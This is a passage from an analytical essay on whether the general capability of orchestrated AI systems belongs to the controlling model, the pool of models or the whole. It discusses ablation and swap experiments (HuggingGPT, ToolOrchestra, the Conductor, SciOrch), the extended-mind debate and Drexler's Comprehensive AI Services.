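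| Planning | −0.003 | −0.029 |

The removal losses add up to 0.204, compared with a total gain of 0.163, so there is much less double counting than in the fictional example. A formula that gives each component the same effect whatever else is present explained about 92 percent of the variation between the 32 versions, so Lewontin's exception roughly applies. Much of that fit probably comes from tool use alone, because versions with it averaged 0.204 and versions without it averaged 0.043.

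The smaller effects were less consistent. Adding instructions for structured reasoning lowered the score of an agent that had only tools from 0.284 to 0.217, but raised the score of an agent that also had planning and reflection from 0.160 to 0.254. These results come from single runs, and the full agent's score varied considerably from run to run, so only the effect of tool use is large enough to leave little doubt.

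Even that effect is hard to interpret, because the text describing the search tools to the model also contained the command for submitting an answer. Removing the tools therefore also removed the normal way to submit answers, as Ming Liu acknowledges, and this caused some of the loss. The equivalent mistake in an assembled system would be to remove the pool and part of the interface together, then attribute the whole loss to the pool.

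The effects also depended on the language model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score by the same amount. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, the agent with tools alone scored 0.396 and the agent with all five components scored 0.398. A component's contribution to a 2023 system may therefore be a poor guide to its contribution to a system with a stronger controller.

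All 32 versions contained the language model, since without it there would have been no agent to test. The model is therefore necessary, but this shows little about how much its quality matters. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) avoids the problem by combining swaps with Shapley values. Its benchmark, CapaBench, divides an agent into modules for jobs such as planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Each module has a default version and a replacement, and the benchmark tests every combination of the two. The Shapley values then divide the improvement over the default agent among the modules, but they don't divide what the default agent could already do.

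Testing every combination of components is rarely practical, since ten components would take 1,024 versions of the system. Counting calls in the records of a working system is easier, but the models the controller calls most often aren't necessarily the ones it relies on most.

Ghosh, Nath and colleagues found this shortcut unreliable in *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026). They trained a small neural network (a router) to direct ten "experts", all general language models with about 8 billion parameters. The experts were versions of three models, mostly with different settings for how random their output was. The router picked the experts one after another, and each read what the previous ones had written. The tasks came from GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (exam questions on many subjects).

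For each expert, the researchers measured how much of the router's probability of handing over work went to it. They then measured how much the router's decision depended on what the expert had written, using this quantity:

*I*(*E*) = ‖ ∇ₕ log *P*(*E* | *x*) ‖

- *P*(*E* | *x*) is the probability that the router picks expert *E* for request *x*.
- *h* is a list of numbers that represents the text *E* has produced.
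- ∇ₕ (the gradient) measures how the logarithm of that probability responds to small changes in *h*, and the double bars give the size of the response.

If *I* is close to zero, the router would pick the expert almost regardless of what the expert wrote, whereas a large *I* means that small changes in that text would change the decision.

The experts that received the most work were not consistently the ones whose text the decisions depended on most. The researchers ranked the ten experts by both measures and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Over five rounds of training, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 for programming, 0.38 to 0.47 for mathematics, and 0.15 to 0.65 for exam questions. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. With ten experts, a moderate correlation could easily fail to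 reach significance, so these figures don't show that the two measures are unrelated.

They also hid single experts from the router and measured how much its pattern of handovers changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. In mathematics, hiding the expert with the highest *I* changed the pattern by 1.38, while hiding the most frequently chosen one changed it by only 0.11. In programming, hiding the most frequently chosen expert had the larger effect, 0.81 against 0.30. For exam questions, the difference varied too much to be clear.

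All of this concerns the router's decisions, not whether its answers are correct. Ghosh and colleagues stress that an expert with a high *I* may be no more accurate than the others. When they hid the expert with the highest *I*, accuracy fell by 2.3 points in mathematics, 3.4 in programming and 5.8 on exam questions. They add that such drops can understate how much a system depended on an expert, because a similar one may take over its work, as with the two depth estimators. Call records can also mislead, as in their example of one expert writing a complete and correct program, after which the router repeatedly calls another that only adds comments.

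### A language model with a chess engine

Removal tests, swap tests and Shapley values all require someone to decide first what the parts of the system are. Suppose a language model that plays chess badly can call a chess engine, a program that only finds strong moves. A user describes a position in ordinary words and asks for the best move. The language model translates the position into the engine's notation, calls the engine and explains the move it returns. Is the language model good at chess?

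The tests give clear results. Without the engine, the moves are bad. Another language model that could copy out the position correctly would produce the same good moves, and a weaker engine would produce worse ones. Two people could accept this and still disagree about whether the language model is good at chess, because only one of them counts the engine as part of the model.

Chess organizations differ on whether players may use engines. At an ordinary tournament, a player who consults an engine is cheating, because the event is supposed to compare people. The International Correspondence Chess Federation, whose players have days to consider a move, allows engines, so its events compare people together with their engines.

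*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some studies examine the bare language model while others examine a system or a model in its environment, and that an ability missing from the first may appear in the others. One of its examples is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Language models failed to coordinate in the game until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and verification, and then they played reasonably well. Studies of the bare model and of the system would therefore reach opposite conclusions about Hanabi, and both would be correct.

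### When a tool becomes part of a mind

Philosophers have long debated whether a tool can be part of the mind that uses it. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers compared two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) recounts their argument that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, and is therefore part of his memory. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes their claim that a person and an external object that act on each other can form "a cognitive system in its own right".

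Clark and Chalmers thought that a useful object must meet further conditions to qualify. *Memory in the Loop* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, lists them. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, he can easily get information from it, and he automatically trusts what he finds there. Clark and Chalmers also suggested, more tentatively, that he must have consciously accepted the information earlier.

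A chess engine could meet some of these conditions. A company could connect it permanently to a language model and make it easy to call. It is less certain that the model would trust the engine's output automatically. In HuggingGPT's tiger example, ChatGPT received conflicting outputs from its specialists and had to choose between them, so it couldn't accept each one automatically, the way Otto accepts what he reads in his notebook.

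Engineers can build in some of the reliance on memory that Otto has by habit. In one version of the agent in *Memory in the Loop*, ordinary program code rather than the language model checked the memory store before every save, and the agent's scores were nearly perfect. But the agent's later use of a stored memory still depended on whether the model chose to look it up.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. They compare this to a thermostat that contains a metal strip. The strip expands and contracts with the temperature of the room, and it affects that temperature through the heating or cooling system. The strip and the room are closely coupled, but only the strip expands. Likewise, Otto's notebook may guide everything he does without any remembering taking place in it.

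They also want a reason, apart from the coupling, to call a process cognitive. One condition they propose is that the process must involve representations whose meaning does not derive from people's conventions. Marks in a notebook fail this condition, because they mean something only to people who can read them. The condition doesn't help much with the chess system, since philosophers disagree about whether a language model's own representations would meet it.

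Some later defenders of the extended mind do not require a tool to do the same job as the brain. *Hallucinating with AI* describes their view that a tool can complement the brain by working quite differently, so that the resulting process would not be the same without it. This view fits the chess engine better than the comparison with memory does, because an engine that searches through millions of positions has little in common with a language model. But a removal test measures whether the process would be the same without the tool, and Adams and Aizawa can reply that such a test shows only dependence. For example, the chess system also depends on electricity, but few people would call the power station part of a chess player.

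Their objection seems right about the language model, since connecting a model to a chess engine does not by itself make the engine's skill the model's own. The objection is weaker against the claim that the assembled system plays good chess, because anyone would count the engine as part of that system.

The comparison with Otto has another weakness. Otto had a mind before he bought the notebook, so if the notebook extended a mind, it was obviously his. When a language model is combined with a chess engine, it isn't obvious which of them has gained an ability. One can describe the combination as a language model that can now play chess, or as a chess engine that can now take requests in English. On the second description, the engine is the part that has become more general. Attributing the whole system's abilities to the language model therefore requires a further argument, for instance that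 the language model controls when the engine runs and not the other way around.

### Workarounds and lasting help

Researchers have to set a boundary before they can score progress toward AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence, each worth 10 percent of the score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

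"A Definition of AGI" argues that developers often use a system's strengths to hide its weaknesses, and that these "capability contortions" can create "a brittle illusion of general capability". In its first example, developers put huge amounts of text into a model's context window, the text it can consider at once, because it cannot store new memories. In its second, they let the model search external documents because it cannot reliably recall what it learned in training. The paper argues that search also hides the lack of a lasting memory that the model updates from its own experience.

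Hendrycks and colleagues do not object to all tools. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be an added module, such as a small set of extra weights that keeps adjusting to the system's experience, so they would not exclude a part merely because someone attached it later. They seem to care whether the part supplies the missing ability or only imitates some of its effects.

Reynolds (2025) responded to their framework the same month in *From Checklists to Clusters*. He accepts that contortions exist but argues that some outside help is genuine *compensation*. People use notebooks, calculators and search engines without anyone calling their intelligence fake, and they can still function, less efficiently, when a tool breaks. He proposes testing an AI system with all its aids, with damaged aids, and with none. Damaging the aids might mean corrupting 30 percent of a database or substituting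 weaker tools.

He illustrates the difference with two hypothetical systems that retrieve facts equally well when everything works:

| Condition | Contortion | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| All aids | 80% | 80% |
| Damaged aids | 45% | 70% |
| No aids | 20% | 65% |

By his provisional thresholds, an aid is compensatory if each step lowers the score by fewer than 20 points, and a contortion if damaging the aids lowers it by more than 30 or removing them makes it collapse almost completely. He also checks whether the system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and whether it retains what it has learned. He argues that a system that scores 90 percent with contorted aids and 45 percent without them should get credit for 45.

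This is a removal test in stages, which distinguish a system that copes with a damaged tool from one that fails as soon as the tool makes mistakes. But the test does not determine where the system ends, which Reynolds decides in advance by making a single model the unit of evaluation. The language model with the chess engine would fail his test because it plays much worse without the engine. So would Visual ChatGPT, whose language model cannot produce pictures itself. Those results are correct for the language models, but they don't show how capable the assembled systems are.

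Otto would probably fail too, because he cannot find the museum without his notebook. Under Reynolds's test, the notebook would count as a contortion, while Clark and Chalmers consider it part of Otto's memory. Otto's failure alone doesn't show which view is right, because Inga would also fail to find the museum after an injury to the part of her brain that stores addresses, and nobody would conclude that her memory had never been hers.

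Reynolds makes a practical argument that does not depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. Tools break and contexts reset, he argues, and a system that collapses when this happens is dangerous to rely on. How much that matters depends on who controls the tools. If a company runs the chess system on its own machines and can keep the engine connected, it has little reason to care how the language model plays alone. But if it sells the language model to others, who may connect it to a different engine or to none, it has to know how the model scores both with and without the original engine.

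## The case that generality belongs to the controlling model

Shen and colleagues describe the language model in HuggingGPT as a "brain" and the specialist models as executors. That comparison suggests an argument for locating the system's generality in the controller:

1. A specialist does no more inside the system than outside it.
2. The interface decides nothing and only carries messages.
3. Changing only the controller changes what the system can do.
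4. The system's generality therefore belongs to the controller.

Shen and colleagues do not present the argument in this form, but several of their results bear on it. If the specialists add nothing new and the interface only passes messages along, the controller is the only part left to which generality could belong. The swap test in the third premise adds some direct evidence. But the elimination assumes that generality must belong to a single part. Someone who attributes it to the parts in combination could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion.

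### Whether a model does more under direction

Visual ChatGPT's depth estimator turns a picture into the same depth map whether a controller or a person calls it. For models like this, which take one fixed kind of input, the premise about specialists is hard to dispute. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues similarly that, for language models working under a controller, coordination cannot extend what any single worker is able to do, and that a stronger model still wins by solving tasks "no arrangement of weaker models can reach".

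Language models often perform below their best when their instructions are poor. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a controller with 7 billion parameters that splits a question into steps and writes instructions for other language models. In one experiment, they made GPT-5 the only model it could call. The system averaged 69.8 percent on three tests, compared with 68.6 percent for GPT-5 alone. The controller could call GPT-5 up to five times per question, which might account for the difference.

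The pool of models can limit what the system can do, even if no model does more inside the system than it does alone. *SciOrch* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on science questions that involve figures from nine disciplines. The best single model answered 42 percent correctly, but at least one of three models had the right answer for 74 percent of the questions, and at least one of all the models tested did for 89 percent. The 74 and 89 percent are upper limits, because reaching them would require always knowing which model to believe. In an assembled system, the controller has to make that choice, so there is a case for crediting both the controller and the pool.

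### What the interface settles in advance

The interface does make some of the decisions. HuggingGPT's filter removes most candidate models before the list reaches ChatGPT. The worked examples in the prompt also affect the plans. When Shen and colleagues increased the number of task types in those examples from two to ten, GPT-3.5's accuracy on single-task requests rose from 43.3 to 52.8 percent. GPT-4's rose only from 65.6 to 67.5 percent, so the weaker controller depended more on the engineers' examples.

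Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in their own system. Training the controller without examples in its prompt reduced its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 64.3 to 54.9 percent. With examples from the same kinds of problem as the training data, it scored 58.3 percent. It reached 64.3 percent when the examples came from other kinds of problem, perhaps because it could not simply copy them.

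*SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct groups of agents, tests the controller with one of three kinds of background information removed at a time. Removing the descriptions of what each subordinate model can do lowered the average score most.

The case for the controller could rest on the weaker premise that the interface doesn't work out how to handle individual requests. This seems right for most of these systems, since engineers make the interface's choices in advance, and it is enough to show that the planning happens in the controller. But the interface may still contribute, because a controller cannot plan with a tool that nobody has described to it.

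### Three controllers for HuggingGPT

The best-known swap test of a controller dates from 2023. Shen and colleagues ran HuggingGPT with three different language models in charge and kept the pool and prompts the same. Two were open models with 13 billion parameters, Alpaca and Vicuna, and the third was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Three human experts judged the results on 130 requests, in percent:

| Controller | Plan could run | Plan suited the request | Result satisfied the request |
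|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13b | 51.0 | 32.2 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna-13b | 79.4 | 58.4 | 15.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.2 | 78.5 | 63.1 |

The system satisfied about nine times as many requests when GPT-3.5 directed the specialists as when Alpaca directed the same specialists. This strongly supports the premise that changing the controller changes what the system can do.

It is less clear which of the controller's jobs made the difference. Vicuna produced suitable plans for 58 percent of requests but satisfied only 16 percent, so much of the loss must have come after planning. It may have chosen unsuitable models, or named them in a format the program could not read. The paper reports model-selection scores only for GPT-3.5, so we cannot tell these explanations apart. If format errors caused many of the failures, part of the gap reflects how well each model followed prompts the team presumably developed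 with OpenAI's models.

A second test measured only planning, so neither the specialists nor the later stages could affect the results. People wrote reference plans for 46 complex requests, and Shen and colleagues checked whether each controller chose the same types of task. On requests that needed a chain of steps, smaller versions of Alpaca and Vicuna got 0 and 7 percent right, while GPT-3.5 got 18 percent and GPT-4 got 41 percent. The test shows that the controllers differed in planning itself, though today's models are far ahead of all four.

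Neither test shows that the system's generality came from the controller. Every request passes through the controller, so a bad one spoils the result however capable the other parts are. If a hospital receptionist sent most patients to the wrong department, far fewer would recover, but that wouldn't show that the receptionist had the medical skill. HuggingGPT's controller does more than a receptionist, since it works out which tasks are needed and in what order, but the swap test would give the same result for both.

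Alpaca and Vicuna were also general language models, so the experiment compared only better and worse general models. It shows that the controller's quality matters, but not that the controller has to be general. Showing that would require testing a narrow controller with the same specialists. The requests combined tasks from Hugging Face's own list, so they tested new combinations of familiar steps rather than adaptability to new kinds of task.

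### Training a small model to direct larger ones

In HuggingGPT, the controller was the most capable language model in the system. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) reversed this arrangement in *ToolOrchestra*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to direct a pool that included GPT-5. The resulting model, Orchestrator-8B, works in the usual tool-calling loop for up to 50 turns.

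Training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task several times and the choices in its better attempts become more likely. The tasks were a public collection of reasoning problems and about 4,000 synthetic tasks in ten fields, such as finance and rail travel. A language model invented the databases, tools and requests for the synthetic tasks. Each task came with a random selection of tools, and prices varied, so that the controller would not learn to rely on one fixed pool.

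Each attempt at a task received this reward:

*R* = *P*₁*M*₁ + *P*₂*M*₂ + … + *P*ₖ*M*ₖ if the attempt solved the task, and *R* = 0 if it did not

- Each *M* is a measurement of the attempt: how often it called a particular tool, whether it succeeded, how much it cost and how long it took. The program rescales each one from 0 to 1 across a batch of attempts. Cost and time enter as negative numbers, so the cheapest attempt gets 1 for cost and the dearest gets 0.
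- Each *P* is a weight from 0 to 1 that states how much the user cares about that measurement.

Suppose, with fictional numbers, that a user gives success and cost a weight of 1 and everything else 0. One attempt solves the task for 10 cents, another solves it for 30 cents, and a third fails after spending 20 cents. The first gets 1 for success and 1 for cost, a reward of 2. The second gets 1 for success and 0 for cost, a reward of 1. The third gets nothing because it failed, even though it cost less than the second. Training then compares each reward with the group's average:

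advantage = (*R* − average *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

The average reward is 1, so the cheap success has a positive advantage and its choices become more likely. The expensive success has an advantage of zero, and the failure has a negative one. The reward doesn't specify how to split up a task or which model is good at what, so the controller has to learn both from the outcomes.

### Reading the results as a crossed experiment

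Su and colleagues compared Orchestrator-8B with language models that did the same job without being trained for it, and also tested most of those models with fewer tools. The results come close to the full table of combinations that Lewontin recommended. The scores below are percentages on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many disciplines. The basic tools are search and program execution. The full pool adds GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and several other language models, including some for programming and mathematics. The last column replaces those language models with a different set that lacks GPT-5.

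| Controller | No tools | Basic tools | Full pool | Different pool, no GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 4.7 | 30.6 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.8 | 4.6 | 19.7 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.2 | 14.0 | 32.8 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 34.6 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 21.2 | 16.4 |
| Orchestrator-8B | – | – | 37.1 | 22.0 |

With the full pool, scores range from 19.7 to 37.1 depending on the controller, so the choice of controller affects what the system can do. But changing only the pool has an even larger effect on Qwen3-8B, whose score rises from 4.7 to 30.6 without any training once it can call other language models. Training it to direct them adds another 6.5 points. There is no result for the trained controller with basic tools alone, so it is unclear how much of its improvement depends on having capable models to call.

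Qwen3-8B probably improved mostly because it could call GPT-5. In a pilot study on 300 of the exam's questions, it delegated to GPT-5 73 percent of the time. Across the three main tests, the untrained version called GPT-5 an average of six times per problem. The trained version called it 1.6 times, spread its other calls among cheaper models and search tools, and cost about a third as much on average.

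GPT-5 did much worse as a controller than as a solver. Its score fell from 35.1 with basic tools to 21.2 with the full pool, the second-lowest among the controllers tested. It mostly called the smaller GPT-5-mini, an average of 5.6 times per problem. Su and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward related models. But they also told controllers to keep costs low in their pilot study, which used the same prompt template, so GPT-5 may partly have been following instructions. Either way, the result is a problem for the view that the system's abilities are simply the controller's, because GPT-5 could have ignored the extra models and kept its 35.1.

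Orchestrator-8B dropped from 37.1 to 22.0 with the different pool. Su and colleagues emphasize that it was still the best controller there and present this as evidence that it can adapt to unfamiliar models. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), however, reports that trained controllers struggle to use workers they have not seen. In its own design, the controller first splits up the task without any information about the workers, then decides how to use the ones it has. This suggests planning transfers to a new pool more easily than knowledge of which models to call.

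But the simpler explanation for the drop to 22.0 is that the new pool was weaker. Its strongest member was probably Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 19.8 with basic tools, about 15 points below GPT-5. Unfamiliarity with the new pool can't be the main reason, because untrained Qwen3-8B had never learned to use either pool and dropped even further, from 30.6 to 12.6.

### Changing the workers instead

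Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much the workers matter. Both used GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that typically require searching and combining information. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* tested a controller with 8 billion parameters and workers of three sizes. When the controller reasoned before acting, the system scored 23.0 percent with workers of either 1.7 billion or 8 billion parameters, and 23.6 percent with workers of 32 billion. The paper concludes that such systems are "planner-limited rather than executor-limited".

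Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, reached nearly the opposite result with a trained 7-billion-parameter controller. They left the controller unchanged and replaced its workers, copies of Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5-mini. The score rose from 20.5 to 45.7 percent on GAIA and from 7.8 to 26.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam.

Lewontin's warning about the range of conditions probably explains the difference. The workers in the first study may have been too similar in ability for the choice of worker to matter, despite their different sizes. In the second study, their abilities were very different. Working alone in an ordinary tool-calling loop, GPT-5-mini scored 29.1 percent on GAIA and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.1 percent. The controller improved both models' scores on this test by about 17 points.

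The first study does not show that a larger controller is better either. With reasoning switched on throughout, a 32-billion-parameter controller scored between 21.2 and 23.6, no better than the 8-billion-parameter one. Scores depended instead on whether the controller reasoned before it delegated.

### The Conductor

Nielsen and colleagues trained a controller, the Conductor, that writes its whole plan in advance, as HuggingGPT's controller does. The plan consists of three lists of equal length, which give the number of the model to call at each step, the instructions for that model, and the earlier results it may read. For one programming problem, the Conductor assigned model 2 to devise an algorithm and model 0 to write the program, with access to model 2's answer. The Conductor is given only the models' numbers, not their names, so it can't rely on anything its training data may have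 contained about GPT-5 or Gemini.

The Conductor's reward is simpler than the one in ToolOrchestra. The Conductor gets 0 if a program can't read the plan, 0.5 if the plan runs but gives a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is correct. After training on 960 problems, it averaged 77.27 percent on seven tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, compared with 74.78 percent for its best worker, GPT-5.

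Part of this gain comes from knowing which worker suits which test. GPT-5 was the best worker on five of the seven tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the other two. Using the best worker for each test would have given an average of about 75.8. The remaining 1.5 points come from finer choices, such as using a different model for a particular question or having one model check another's work. The gain was larger when Nielsen and colleagues limited the workers to short answers with minimal reasoning. Under those limits, the Conductor averaged 72.4 percent on four tests, and the best worker averaged 64.1.

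The paper also tested larger models in the Conductor's place, without training them for the role. GPT-5 averaged 60.0 percent on four tests when it directed all seven workers, and 70.0 when it could call only the three strongest. Its scores elsewhere in the paper imply an average of about 72 when working alone. As a controller, it often asked a weak model to check the final answer, which often spoiled the format. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better directing the three strongest models (71.6) than working alone (about 67), but the trained Conductor, a far smaller model, reached 75.6.

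How well a model answers questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it directs other models. In both studies, small models trained to direct a particular pool did so better than much larger models without that training. Some of what they learned was specific to the pool, such as which model tends to get the format wrong. If a controller has to learn facts like these, its skill is partly specific to that pool, but the argument for the controller depends on the skill carrying over to any pool.

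### How capable a controller has to be

A controller that can't produce a usable plan can't direct other models, however good they are. In preliminary trials for SciOrch, a model with 4 billion parameters "failed to emit valid decompositions", so Guo and colleagues used a version with 8 billion. Working alone, the larger version answered 27.5 percent of their 240 science questions correctly. It scored 40.0 percent as an untrained controller of 16 commercial models and 56.7 percent after training.

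The improvement was not due to the small model learning more science. When Guo and colleagues trained it to answer the questions itself, it never scored above 31.2 percent. As a controller, it learned something about which models to call. In six of the nine disciplines, it most often called the model that did best alone. In the other three, it called a different model most often, perhaps because the best model for a whole question is not always the best at reading its graph.

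The controlling model has no fixed minimum size. A 3-billion-parameter version of the Conductor produced valid plans, and by the end of training it chose the same workers in the same proportions as the larger version. It still scored lower, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to its less skillful instructions. SciOrch's controller faced different demands because it had to interpret scientific figures, whereas the Conductor received text-only questions and had worked examples in its prompt.

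In another experiment, however, the system kept most of its performance when the Conductor wrote no instructions. The Conductor chose the workers and the order of steps as usual, but every worker received the same instruction, to solve the user's question. The score on LiveCodeBench fell from 64.3 to 58.6 percent, and on three other tests it fell by less than a point.

Some systems don't use any text from the controller. The controller in *TRINITY* (2025) is a small language model with an extra output layer, which takes the model's internal representation of the request as input. For a pool of *L* language models, the layer produces *L* + 3 numbers: a score for each model and a score for each of three roles the chosen model can play. The system discards any text the small model writes, and the models in the pool write the prompts instead. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a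 version of this design without roles, so the controller produces only one score per model.

These controllers come closer than Alpaca or Vicuna to the missing experiment with a narrow controller. They still depend on a general language model to interpret the request, but they can only choose a model from a short list. This works because the models on the list can plan and write. A depth estimator can't, so the same controller directing Visual ChatGPT's image models could start the flower request but could not specify what the new picture should show.

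### General models on both sides

ToolOrchestra, the Conductor and SciOrch often achieve impressive results with a small controller, but none of them shows narrow parts combining into a general system, because their pools consist largely or entirely of generalist tools. ToolOrchestra's pool also includes models built for programming and mathematics, but Orchestrator-8B made an average of only 0.3 calls to them per problem, out of 4.9 calls to other language models.

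Comparing each system with the strongest general model in its pool gives a rough removal test for the controller, since it shows what remains if users send their requests straight to that model. For ToolOrchestra, the model working alone has the basic tools:

| System and test | Strongest model alone | With the trained controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOrchestra, Humanity's Last Exam | 35.1 | 37.1 | 2.0 |
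| The same with the pool without GPT-5 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 2.2 |
| Conductor, average of seven tests | 74.8 | 77.3 | 2.5 |
| SciOrch, average of five runs | 52.9 | 55.2 | 2.3 |

The controller adds little more than two points in each case. It can add more, as it did when the Conductor's workers had to keep their answers short. On FRAMES, a test whose questions each require several Wikipedia articles, Orchestrator-8B scored 73.8 using the pool that excluded GPT-5, about 10 points more than Claude Opus 4.1 with basic tools. SciOrch's margin may be slightly inflated. Guo and colleagues selected 94 of its 240 questions by keeping only those that at least one of five leading models could answer, which favors a system that can choose among them.

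Defenders of the controller can reply that even Qwen3-8B is a general language model. It answers few hard questions correctly, but it can read a request on any subject and work out what kind of help the request needs. On this view, the controller makes the system general, and GPT-5 makes it better at hard questions. This distinction is fair, because Humanity's Last Exam measures how well a system answers hard questions, and a model can score low on it while still handling a very wide range of easier ones.

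But GPT-5 can also read a request on any subject. If users sent their requests straight to it, they would lose a couple of points and some savings, but they could probably still get the same kinds of task done. The controller in these systems is general, but the system would be general without it. In HuggingGPT and Visual ChatGPT, by contrast, only the controller can interpret an unfamiliar request. The argument for the controller is therefore much stronger when the pool contains only specialists, though its main experimental support there is still a 2023 comparison of three general language models.

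## The case that generality belongs to the whole set of models

Visual ChatGPT could turn a yellow flower into a red cartoon flower, although ChatGPT could not draw and none of the image models could plan the steps. One explanation is that the ability belonged to all of them together:

1. No single part of the system can do the full range of tasks.
2. The whole system can.
3. A capability belongs to the smallest thing that has it.
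4. The system's generality therefore belongs to the whole.

The argument begins with something the parts lack, so it is not an example of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole has whatever properties its parts have.

The premise about the smallest thing keeps people from crediting an ability to something needlessly large, such as the entire data center. But it doesn't always identify a single set of parts. If a pool contains two equally good depth estimators, the system needs only one of them, so two sets tie for smallest.

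The argument also rules out attributing generality to the pool by itself. Several of the 22 image models accept a written description, instruction or question, but none can choose which other models a request needs and connect their results. The smallest system that can handle the flower request includes ChatGPT and the Prompt Manager, so the argument supports attributing generality to the assembled system, with its connections, rather than to a collection of models.

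Whether any single part can do "the full range" depends on how wide a range generality requires. ChatGPT qualifies alone if a wide range of text tasks is enough, but not if a general system must also handle pictures. The premise that no single part can do the full range is more clearly false for ToolOrchestra and the Conductor, because their pools included GPT-5. A fair test of the argument therefore needs a pool of narrow models.

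### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest version of this view. Drexler proposes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general intelligence is a property of a growing collection of services. Much of the research on AI risk had instead assumed that very advanced AI would be a single agent with goals of its own. A service is a task done for a client, which can be a person or another program. Rohin Shah's summary (2019), which has the same title as the report, adds that a service delivers limited results with limited resources in a limited time.

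However large the collection is, someone will eventually want a task that no service covers. Drexler's solution is to include a service that develops new services. In Shah's example, this service cannot edit genomes, but it can create another that learns to do so. The collection can therefore extend itself to meet a new demand, even though no single member can do everything. Drexler describes this general capacity as "a pool of functionality" and denies that it is a thing or an agent.

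He also distinguishes learning from competence, which correspond roughly to adaptability and coverage. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. We would still consider the expert intelligent if a drug stopped them from forming new long-term memories. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence, because a released model can stay fixed while a different process trains its successor. In CAIS, services such as translation provide the coverage, and the services that develop other services provide the adaptability.

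A large collection needs a way to find the right service for each request. Drexler suggests representing requests and services as lists of numbers, called vectors, so that similar ones lie close together. One common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*q* · *k*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*k*‖)

- *q* is the vector for the request, and *k* is the vector for a service.
- *q* · *k* is the result of multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products.
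- ‖*q*‖ and ‖*k*‖ are the lengths of the vectors.

In a made-up example, each vector has two entries, which measure how much a task involves pictures and how much it involves sound. An image classifier's vector is (1, 0) and a speech transcriber's is (0, 1). A request to label a photo, with vector (0.9, 0.1), has a similarity of 0.99 to the classifier and 0.11 to the transcriber, so it goes to the classifier. A request that involves pictures and sound equally, with vector (0.7, 0.7), has a similarity of 0.71 to each, and probably neither model can complete it alone.

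Vectors used in practice have tens to thousands of entries, and size is not a serious obstacle to searching them. Drexler cites a 2017 search method that finds the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. The retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

He pictures each service as a tile that covers part of a space of tasks. A request that falls between tiles goes to a service that trains a new model for that kind of task. If that fails, the request goes to AI research services, which search for new model designs, training methods and data. Each level covers more tasks but takes longer and costs more on first use.

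The premise about the smallest thing creates a problem for this view. If someone deleted the translation service, the development services could build another. Without the development services, the remaining services would still cover the same tasks but could no longer add new ones. The adaptability therefore belongs to the development services and whatever they rely on, which may be a small part of the collection.

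Drexler could reply that development is the work of many services, which interpret requests, suggest designs, test systems and monitor them in use. He argues that none of these tasks requires universal competence. The argument that generality belongs to the whole set would then apply to a smaller set, the development services. But in 2019 people still had to define the range of designs that automated research could search, so part of the adaptability came from people.

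Many current systems lack this second layer. Cui and colleagues, for example, describe their pool as closed. Their controller can pick any permitted pair of a model and an action, such as reading a document or running code, but it cannot add new models or kinds of action.

### Replies to Drexler

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single system can do nearly everything. But he doubts that a collection of services is the best route to general capability, because he argues that many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, while writing his comments, he kept an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revised it as he went, and drew on broad background knowledge. He doesn't see how one service could have done the understanding and another the writing.

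Ngo allows that a very capable system could have modules, but he objects to requiring that people specify each module's job, or even understand it, because systems that learn their own internal structure tend to perform better. Drexler needs each service to have a known task. Otherwise, Ngo points out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and we would learn little from calling a system a collection of services.

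He also argues that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, merging those services is probably more efficient, especially if the merged system can learn new tasks quickly. The result would be the kind of general system that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary.

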